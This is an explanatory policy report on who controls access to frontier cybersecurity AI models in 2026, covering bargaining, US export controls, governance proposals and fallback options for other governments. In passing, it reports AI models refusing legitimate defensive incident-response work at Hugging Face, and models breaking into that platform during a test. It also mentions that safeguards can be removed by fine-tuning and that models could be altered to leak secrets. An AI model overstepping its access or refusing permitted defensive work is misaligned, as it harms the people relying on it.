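The risk of sudden withdrawal lowers v. If access has a 30 percent chance of disappearing when the buyer needs it, and would then be worth nothing, v falls from 100 to 70.

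| Illustrative case | v | d | c | Price | Gain to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 100 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Rival's offer worth 60 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 30% risk of withdrawal, no alternative | 70 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 30% risk of withdrawal, rival's offer worth 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Buyer already relies on the model | 100 | −20 | 10 | 65 | 55 |

An unreliable supplier therefore hurts itself as well as its customers. If the buyer also has a decent alternative, neither side has anything left to gain from a deal.

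The last row shows why a supplier might threaten withdrawal anyway. A buyer that has built the model into its systems and let its own skills decline would be worse off after a cut-off than if it had never had access. Its outside option is then below zero, so the supplier can demand more when the terms are renewed. But other buyers will notice and value the next offer less.

The formula assumes an even split for convenience. An agency that expects attacks next month can't wait as long as a supplier with a hundred other customers, so it would probably have to pay more than the formula predicts.

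The bargaining power that comes from controlling a particular model also falls within months, until a new generation restores the supplier's advantage. In April, a government without access to Mythos Preview had no close substitute. By the end of November, it could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's network tests.

Suppliers can also offer foreigners a weaker version instead of nothing. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts "capability tiering", in which different countries get different versions of the same American systems. Fable and Mythos already work somewhat like this. Europeans could buy Fable 5 from July, so ENISA was bargaining over the difference between the two models. For office work, that difference is worth much less than the full value of Mythos, but for testing attacks it is large.

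### Washington and its developers

In early 2026 a developer could still refuse its own government. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, recounts that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer authorised to work on classified American networks. The Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It later asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, but officials wanted its Mythos model enough to work around the dispute, and the National Security Agency was using it by late April.

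The June directive changed the balance of bargaining power because it threatened Anthropic's sales as well as its government contracts. Anthropic's only practical alternative to an agreement was not to sell the two models at all, since it could hardly move to another country in time.

This is the best documented exchange among the three relationships because Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments in his letters as he relaxed and then withdrew the controls. However, Anthropic was already doing some of what it promised.

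The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, American developers must expect that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning. In the week the controls ended, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the US government to take a 5 percent stake in the company. A government that owned shares would have a financial reason not to block the company's sales. However, no public evidence links the proposal to the release of GPT-5.6, which officials were still holding back at the time. Foreign customers might also trust a partly state-owned supplier less.

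### Washington and London

Britain's main asset is AISI's testing skill, which saves American officials and companies work. In the illustration, if AISI's findings are worth 30 to the American side, the supplier's net cost of giving AISI access falls from 10 to −20, and the price falls from 55 to 40. Britain may already be providing test results in exchange for access.

Washington controls what the developers can share and has intelligence that Britain wants. Britain contributes intelligence too, through GCHQ, but threatening to withhold it would be dangerous. Farrell and Newman note that America's European allies relied heavily for their own security on its willingness to share surveillance data. The December warning about cryptography, which reached Britain through intelligence channels, suggests that this is still true.

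In October, the White House reversed its request to delay British tests, 17 days after news of the request. Reports of the reversal give no reason for it and describe no concession by Britain. Britain may have conceded something in private, or American officials may have decided that they were losing useful test results.

### Brussels and the American firms

The EU has a large market, legal powers over the models sold there and an important company in the chip industry. American developers have the models, but Washington can overrule them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes them reluctant to abandon foreign customers. The June directive showed that a government order can override that commercial interest.

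Most of the threats Europe could make would hurt Europe too much to carry out. If the Commission ordered Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic would lose sales and European companies would lose a tool they use every day. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Blocking their export would eventually hurt American AI developers, but it would also hurt ASML and the Asian factories that make chips for Europe. The Dutch government decides on export licences, so Brussels could not make this threat alone. Farrell and Newman found the same weakness in finance, where the EU's powers were too fragmented for it to control SWIFT, although SWIFT is based in Belgium.

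Sevenard and Cook conclude that Europe will lack reciprocal leverage, and quote a fictional scenario set in 2031 in which "obvious retaliation is self-defeating". Their argument is persuasive about bans and embargoes, but less so about smaller measures such as formal demands for documents, which are easy for the EU to issue and take up a developer's time.

A rival's offer may have helped the EU more than any threat. OpenAI's offer of its cyber model became public on 11 May, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos Preview about three weeks later. The illustration predicts this order, since a rival's offer reduces what the other supplier can demand. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Commission officials also travelled to San Francisco in between, and Anthropic was already planning a wider expansion of Glasswing.

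BDM reported that by September ENISA was testing both GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. Having two suppliers protects the agency against one raising its demands, but not against an order from Washington, because both companies are American. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, stressed that the EU had not received the newest model. A supplier gives up less by sharing a model it has already replaced, which may have made agreement easier.

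The known conditions concerned how ENISA would use and secure the model, and were not political concessions of the kind the illustration describes. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July, but the Commission had proposed this in November 2025, months before Mythos became public, so the delay is unlikely to have been a concession made in return for the model.

### What the United Arab Emirates paid

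The clearest example of a country accepting conditions in return for access concerns hardware. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The campus depends on American chips, which the United States can still withhold after construction begins.

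A European agency asking to test one model is in a different position from the Emirates, which had money to offer and wanted a physical product that no other country could supply in comparable quality and quantity. The Emirati case shows that the US government will attach political conditions to AI technology, but not that it attached any to Mythos.

### GPS, encryption and CoCom

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that possibility was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They see a close parallel with AI, because even friendly countries could not fully trust American assurances.

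The parallel with GPS is right about trust but misleading about the remedy. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, and a delay of 16 years was tolerable because the task of finding a position on a map had not changed. A European model that took even two years to match Mythos 5 would arrive several generations late. GPS also can't show the American government who is using it, because receivers only pick up signals, whereas a hosted model receives everything its users send.

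In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The policy failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code, and officials had removed most of the controls by 2000. Sherman (2026) argues more generally in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have been far less effective for digital goods than for physical ones.

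This history is a poor guide to Mythos because Anthropic keeps the model's weights on servers it controls and could end access worldwide within hours. No government could have done that to encryption software, which fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary computer. The history is a good guide to open-weight models, which anyone can copy once they are public.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its members, including America's allies, agreed on lists of machines and blueprints to control. In June 2026 the allies had no say and were among those cut off. A provider can also switch off a hosted model after granting access, whereas a machine tool that had reached Moscow kept working even if the seller changed its mind.

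A modern CoCom would be more useful for chip-making equipment than for models, because the Netherlands and Japan make machines that the United States needs, while no ally makes a rival to Mythos. The allies would therefore have less to contribute to model controls, and less power over the rules, than CoCom's members had.

### Do the controls protect allies or help China?

American controls can protect people outside the United States. If they keep a foreign intelligence service from using Mythos 5, a Danish power company is also safer, at no cost to Denmark. Tech Policy Press reports that American officials acted partly because they suspected that organisations in China could use American models to attack critical infrastructure. The danger was real. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that, in 2025, a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude in an espionage campaign against about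 thirty organisations. But the benefit depends on stopping attackers, and it shrinks if the controls also stop Danish defenders from using the model.

The interruptions were also short. The export order lasted 18 days, and few organisations can have suffered lasting damage from losing Fable 5 for that long. The main harm is that customers are now less confident of keeping access. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions within a week. Chatham House called the administration's approach "volatile". In the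 illustration, this loss of confidence corresponds to a higher estimate of the risk of withdrawal.

Farrell and Newman expected lasting change in networks to come mainly from allies who decided that the United States was abusing its position. So far, allies have complained about the networks but stayed in them. The EU kept negotiating for access to Mythos after the June shutdown and accepted it in September, so it still thought access was worth having.

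American critics of the order worried more about losing customers to China. In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while still selling Chinese developers the chips to build their own model. Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google and Stripe, said in the same article that the policy gave companies everywhere a reason to use cheaper Chinese models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar argument about countries choosing their AI suppliers. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) thinks European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere, because nobody can suddenly ban an open model. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading in any case.

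The price difference makes this plausible. Gordon (2026) reported in June that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. The gap also makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. Customers already had a strong reason to choose DeepSeek before 12 June, so growth in its use afterwards would not show that the order caused the growth. Defenders who needed a model as strong as Mythos had no Chinese substitute in June. The argument became stronger in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available as one.

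American policy could weaken this alternative. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies protested, followed by a coalition that included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski note that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both companies may sincerely fear models with weak safeguards, but they would also profit from restrictions. In the illustration, removing the rival's offer raises the price from 25 to 55.

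China could also end this option by restricting downloads of its models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. According to Compliance Week, Beijing published rules in 2023 for releasing models and would need to extend them only slightly to control whether weights leave the country. A buyer who had switched from American to Chinese models would then depend on Beijing for each new version. The copies it had already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind with each release.

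## Should a single company decide who gets the most powerful models?

Anthropic had good reasons to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026, but no company should keep choosing who gets such models without published rules and an outside body that can review its choices. Handing the decision to a national government doesn't solve the problem by itself. When the US government took over part of the decision in June, most of the objections to Anthropic's choices applied to the government too, and two applied more strongly.

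### Five objections

The people affected by Anthropic's decisions about access had no say in them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, quotes the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as objecting that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". If Anthropic leaves out the firm that writes a country's hospital software, patients there bear the risk, and they can't vote Anthropic's managers out. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who advised the Commission on its code of practice, was also concerned that a private company controlled models with such wide effects. According to The Decoder, she wanted rules on disclosure and oversight. Just Security thought Anthropic's choices looked reasonable but warned that the next company's might not, and that no government could have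 stopped a general release.

Anthropic published too little detail about its criteria for anyone to check them. It described its members in a sentence or two, did not explain how it ranked candidates, and withheld more than 40 names. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that developers may need tiers of access but asks who sets them and on what published criteria. She adds that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had.

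Anthropic also applied a hidden rule to its public model, Fable 5. According to the Stimson Center, when the model launched on 9 June, if a filter suspected distillation, Anthropic switched the user to a weaker model without telling them. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

Anthropic could also profit from its choices. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* calls the programme the company's "most concrete enterprise moat". The June expansion coincided with a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion, and with a confidential draft filing for a stock-market listing. More than 200 large organisations were learning to work with Mythos, and many of them might later pay for it.

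Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, that the members could also use the model to improve their products and get ahead of excluded rivals. There is no public proof that any did. But Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, said in April that his bank was working with Mythos and looking for places in its infrastructure where it would see "continuous improvement" (The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, 2026). That sounds broader than repairing flaws. However, UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, points out that Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling the model to everyone.

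Organisations that Anthropic left out had no right of appeal. They could only complain, and complaints worked best for those with influence. By 17 April the Bank of England had pressed Anthropic on behalf of British banks and announced that they would start getting access the following week, according to Nolan. A regional hospital group can't apply that kind of pressure. Anthropic also changed its confidentiality terms under pressure, so that Glasswing members could share their findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, as Tech Brew reported.

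The last objection is that Anthropic favoured its own country. All the launch partners were American, and the Bundesbank's president soon asked for a level playing field. Anthropic gave critics some support by writing in its launch announcement that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". American software is used worldwide, which explains much of the partner list, but not why American banks got a head start.

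### The case for letting Anthropic choose

Someone had to choose quickly, and no public body was ready. The EU could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and Trump's executive order was almost two months away. California already had a law on frontier models and New York had just passed one, but Just Security notes that neither law lets regulators halt a release. If Anthropic had waited for a public process, nobody would have used Mythos to repair anything in the meantime.

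Releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue from the principle of doing no harm that a tool's maker should withhold it if it helps attackers much more than defenders. They acknowledge that this contradicts the hacker tradition of full disclosure, which favours publishing tools and flaws to force software makers to act. That tradition makes more sense for a single flaw, which a company can fix in a week, than for a model that finds thousands of them.

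Some foreign officials praised Anthropic's restraint. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called the company's handling of Mythos "a good example of a responsible company", although banks under her supervision had no access. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called working with defenders first "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026).

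Neither Lagarde nor Solomon was endorsing private control. Lagarde also said that no governance framework existed for such models and that officials needed to work on one. Solomon had met Anthropic that morning and was still in talks with it, so he had reason to be polite. Osman (2026) reports that the Canadian MP Raquel Dancho thought Canada lacked the laws to deal with the risks. Two months later, the American export order cut off Canadians along with everyone else.

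A developer is also ordinarily free to choose its customers, and staged releases are not new. RUSI notes that OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for disinformation. A customer that one supplier turns away can usually go to another, but when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, no other company sold an equivalent. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose abilities Happe and colleagues rate as comparable.

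Competition law limits this freedom too, especially when a supplier brings rival companies together. Singh suggests the business review letter procedure, in which companies ask the US Justice Department whether a plan would break antitrust law. The department could look at how long members would have exclusive access, what they may use the model for, and whether security required such a short list of members.

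These replies are a stronger defence of restricting Mythos than of how Anthropic chose the recipients. Urgency explains why Anthropic held no consultation in April, but not why security teams had to wait until October for a programme they could apply to. An application form and a page of criteria would not have taken six months to write. The Stimson Center, which opposes tight restrictions in general, concedes that a temporary one may have been right for the first model of its kind, but fears that less scrupulous companies will use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers users receive.

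### Anthropic's own view

Anthropic agrees with part of the criticism. In a television interview aired in November 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one", according to Fortune. He was talking about AI in general, five months before he had to decide about Mythos.

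When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that an independent body, with members from business and government, "might be the ideal home" for such cybersecurity projects in the medium term. The company did not say that this body should choose who gets the models. In October Anthropic was still setting the terms itself.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He worried that it would be unsafe to entrust AI entirely to companies or to governments.

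His proposal would settle whether a model is safe enough to release, but not who gets a restricted model first. The power to pause releases that Just Security recommends has the same gap, because the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. Under either plan, Anthropic could still have chosen the members of Glasswing by itself.

### How the US government did

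Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered Amodei's essay on 10 June. Two days later the government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* reported that some people saw poetic justice in this, but itself called the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious".

Elected leaders run the US government, and courts and Congress can check them, so Americans had more say in its decisions, and more chance to appeal them, than they had with Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that in March a federal court in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, finding that officials had meant to punish the company. In the summer, a customer sued over the export order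 and members of Congress questioned officials about it. A hospital in Lisbon gained little from any of this, because its patients don't vote in American elections and the Commerce Department published no way for a foreign organisation to get onto its list of approved users.

The government was more secretive than Anthropic. The company had published short criteria in April and fuller ones in June, while the White House did not publish its framework for new models and based it partly on a classified test. Hurel contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when officials may demand access to a model. She thinks "trusted partner" has become a political label used in place of a technical one.

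The government doesn't sell AI models, but it has its own interests. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that breaks into foreign computers can benefit when flaws in foreign software go unfixed, so it has a motive to keep the list of users short. There is no evidence that the NSA acted on that motive. A government can also use access to discipline a company. On 5 June, a week before the export order, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

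The preference for the United States became open policy. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were all American, and in September an official justified the United States testing new models before Britain by saying that American companies had made them. Anthropic, by contrast, had invited organisations in more than 15 countries by early June.

The government managed even its own access poorly. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some NSA users had lost access to Mythos 5. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. A source told CNBC that the programme would also decide which companies could use new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* objected that the government had acquired this power without legislation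 or a regulatory agency.

Some of the administration's allies also disliked the result. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against abandoning the president's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI, which complied with the government's requests, said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

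This was one administration improvising with a law written for other purposes. A government with a clear statute and a well-funded testing body might serve its own citizens much better, but it would still have little reason to give a Portuguese hospital access before an American one.

### Three possible deciders

The table compares a company bound by published rules with a national government and an international body. In April, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was fully bound by such rules. The judgments about the government are based on the American record in 2026. Those about the international body are predictions, because no such body has the power to decide who gets the models.

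| | Company under published rules | National government | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Hours to block, weeks to reopen | Years to set up |
| Expertise | Knows the model best, foreign infrastructure poorly | Knows attackers well, but has a small civilian testing budget | Would have to borrow staff |
| Accountability | Weak unless outsiders can enforce the rules | Courts, legislature and voters at home | To its member states |
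| Fairness to outsiders | Fair if foreigners can apply and get reasons | Poor | Best in principle, though large members may dominate |

A company acting alone can clearly decide faster. But its expertise is uneven, because Anthropic knows what Mythos can do but has no special knowledge of which small supplier keeps Portugal's power grid running. National cyber agencies abroad do know this, so good rules would let them nominate candidates for access.

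Published rules would also force a company to write down its political judgments. If it favoured democracies, it would have to name the countries that qualify and decide what to do when an elected government starts ignoring its courts. If it favoured "credible defenders", it would have to say whether a state-owned telephone company counts. A private company has no good claim to decide such questions for everyone, but readers could at least see and dispute its answers.

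Public bodies could narrow the gap in speed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any check before release will probably be rushed. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests examining the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Officials who had studied a model in August would already know something about it when its developer announced a launch in September.

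Because setting standards is slow, Hurel proposes doing it in stages. Companies and governments could agree now on basic disclosure, a common vocabulary for types of access, and criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, and leave formal standards for later. She argues that a common standard would also protect developers, because it would be harder for a government to pressure them one at a time.

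### Bengio's proposal, and China's place in it

Bengio wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee how companies develop and release advanced AI. He also wants governments, especially the US government, to give companies clearer duties not to harm other countries' infrastructure. He told Nolan that because attacks with these models will not stop at American targets, "this has to be an international affair".

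The comparison with the FDA is only partly apt, because the FDA decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell in the United States but does not normally decide which country gets the first doses. A similar agency for AI could have judged whether Mythos was too dangerous to release, but it would have needed a further mandate to decide whether a German bank or an American one should get access.

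One objection to an international process is that it would be slow. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict software for breaking into computers. The rules also hindered researchers who shared information about flaws across borders. Happe and colleagues recount that after protests between 2015 and 2017, the United States refused to apply the text as written and the members narrowed it. Correcting the mistake took about four years, while a downloadable rival to Mythos Preview appeared after about seven months.

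Regulating early also has risks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in April that rules made too soon can miss their target or distort the technology, though waiting too long can leave it out of control.

The other worry is leaks. If officials from dozens of countries could use Mythos or read its list of unrepaired flaws, some might pass what they learned to their own intelligence services. Companies leak too. In late March Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Outsiders also reportedly got into Mythos Preview on launch day. But a body with many member states has more people to watch, and some of them may leak on purpose.

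Both worries are smaller if the international body does less. It could approve the criteria in advance, hear complaints from organisations a company had refused, and publish its decisions, while the company kept choosing quickly who gets access. To judge a complaint, the body would need to know what the organisation does and why the company refused it, but would not need the model or a list of flaws.

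China is harder to bring into an agreement, but Bengio thinks any serious one must include it. In April he estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, and he feared that open models could become more dangerous than Mythos because users can remove their safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in November, so his estimate of the delay seems to have been roughly right. An agreement among Western countries could not have stopped Kimi's release.

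China could agree to test powerful models before anyone publishes their weights, even if it stays out of access programmes and its companies don't get Mythos. It would probably want something in return, such as chips. But Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and attract other countries to their coalition one by one. His coalition could start sooner because its members already cooperate, but it would leave Chinese developers free to publish whatever they like.

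Checking compliance might be easier than it first appears. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the training of AI models, with verification central because the two sides don't trust each other. A promise not to publish dangerous weights is much simpler to check than a limit on training, since everyone can see when weights are published, but a promise not to use a model secretly for espionage would be almost impossible to check.

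Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and China announced a new dialogue on AI as a result. The United States had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. Neither government had an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so it was uncertain who would conduct the talks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds more common ground on testing models before release than on any other measure. Such testing is also the part of Bengio's plan that requires the least of either side.

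The United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings (2026), but it can't compel them to act on what they discuss. Chatham House considers global rules impossible without the United States and says the Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries. Before a summit in India in February, Bengio told Transformer that he expected informal coordination to come before any treaty (*Yoshua Bengio*).

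A modest version could begin without a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals, and let a panel with foreign members review disputed cases. Such a panel could have asked Anthropic in April why access was less urgent for a European bank than for an American one, though it could not have overruled the Commerce Department in June.

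## What can governments without frontier developers do?

A government without a frontier developer in its country can't make an American company keep serving it, but it can make sure that its hospitals, banks and cyber agencies still have useful AI when access stops. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, recommend a layered strategy: agreements on continued access, domestic computers for running models, stored copies of open-weight models, resources pooled with other countries, trained people, and ordinary cyber security. They think a country that starts with little AI capability should not try to train frontier models.

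The cheapest of these measures would have helped most on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is partly because the order happened to leave every other American model on sale.

### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt them and offer remedies if it cut them off. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also want American models to run on servers in Europe, with joint safety testing and emergency procedures that don't suddenly exclude allies. To secure these terms, governments would mainly have to make concessions or work to ensure that excluding them would hurt Americans. The three professors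 would start with ASML's chip-making equipment and the expertise of Imec, a research centre in Leuven.

A contract with Anthropic can bind only Anthropic. Suppose a German bank's contract promises 30 days' notice before the company withdraws a model. If a government order gives the company 90 minutes and threatens criminal penalties, Anthropic will obey the order, and the bank can hope for compensation at best. Hosting the model on servers in Frankfurt would not have helped in June, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere.

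An agreement between governments could bind the administration itself, but a president can drop a political declaration at will. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and such agreements usually contain an exception for national security, the ground Lutnick relied on. An exemption for allies that Congress wrote into export law would give the firmest protection. Congress did something similar for weapons with a 2023 law, which led to an exemption that has freed much defence trade with Britain and Australia from licences since September 2024. An administration could still interpret the exceptions in such a law broadly, and a court might not rule in time, because most cases take longer than the June order, which lasted less than three weeks.

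A guarantee would therefore be weakest in a crisis, when Washington would most want to break it. Even so, a duty to consult might have helped allies get their own hospitals and power companies onto the list of 26 June, which contained only American organisations. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have obtained such a promise by early December.

### Running models on domestic computers

A government that holds a model's weights can run it on its own machines, where no foreign provider can switch it off. Running a trained model (inference) costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that inference for a country's sensitive government and infrastructure work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

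A single organisation needs much less. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, the open model it released in July. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, though a small installation would probably cost more per chip and serve only a limited number of users. A large bank can easily afford such an installation, while a hospital would do better to share a national service.

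Britain's public AI computing capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) within a year of a January 2025 plan, largely because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The government has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion by 2030. In June 2026 it published a £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes £750 million for a national supercomputer planned for 2030.

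The EU is spending more. On 30 July the Commission offered €10 billion to companies that build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total would come to about €4.3 billion ($4.9 billion) per site, which is near the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range for a cluster of that size, so the budget is realistic if the private money arrives. The seven sites together would have at least 700,000 chips, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in the United States already had about 550,000 in August.

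Critics point out that the chips are American. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 percent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and that four fifths of those partners are American. It concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another. This is right about future purchases but less so about a sudden cut-off, since the chips in Bristol kept working on 13 June when Fable 5 did not.

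Getting models to run on domestic computers is the harder problem. American developers refused to give Britain their model weights in 2023, and they have more reason to refuse now. The open models a country can download therefore limit how useful its computers are.

### Open-weight models in reserve

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the weights themselves, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. They should also practise switching regularly, so that losing access to a model would leave them with a weaker tool instead of none.

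Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, needed such a fallback in July, even though no provider had cut off its access. OpenAI's models had broken into the platform during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but those models refused much of the work because of their safeguards. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A reserve is therefore also useful when a commercial model's safeguards wrongly block defensive work.

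The strongest open models have mostly come from China, which brings other risks. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, warned in June that Chinese open models have weaker safeguards. Weaker safeguards matter little to a bank that wants a model to examine attacks on its own code, but hidden behaviour would matter more. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, warned that someone could alter a model to send out a company's secrets. Stock's company sells a competing product, but the risk is real. To limit it, the bank can run the model on machines without an internet connection and give it few permissions, though engineers would still have to check any repair it writes.

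After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. The think tank CEPS sees this as a failure of enforcement, but it is also why a stored model makes a good reserve. CEPS wants Europe to place legal duties on platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face. A government that wanted to keep a reserve model and also adopt these duties would have to download the model before tightening the rules.

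The same openness helps attackers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. A national reserve doesn't add to this danger, because attackers can download the same models themselves. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models would mainly hurt countries that can't train their own.

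A stored model also becomes outdated. Open models have trailed the American frontier by about five months, and the lag would grow if Beijing stopped the releases. Woodward and Rogoyski call this kind of capability "a floor, not parity". It's enough for sorting alerts and reviewing code, but may not be enough against an attacker with a newer model.

### Can Europe build its own?

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, has made the most serious attempt. In May it was developing a cybersecurity model for banks without access to Mythos, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers, "You can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos." He also called the discussion around Mythos "fear-mongering", although it was helping him find customers.

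The French bank BNP Paribas extended its partnership with Mistral for three years and was reportedly testing a cyber model, according to Heise Online's *European answer to Mythos*. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank had warned banks they would be structurally behind if attackers got such a model and the banks did not.

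On 29 October Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a general model that it also promotes for cyber defence. It is unclear how Large 4 relates to the model that BNP was testing. Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, which was level with the best Chinese open model but well below Mythos 5.1's 60.9 percent.

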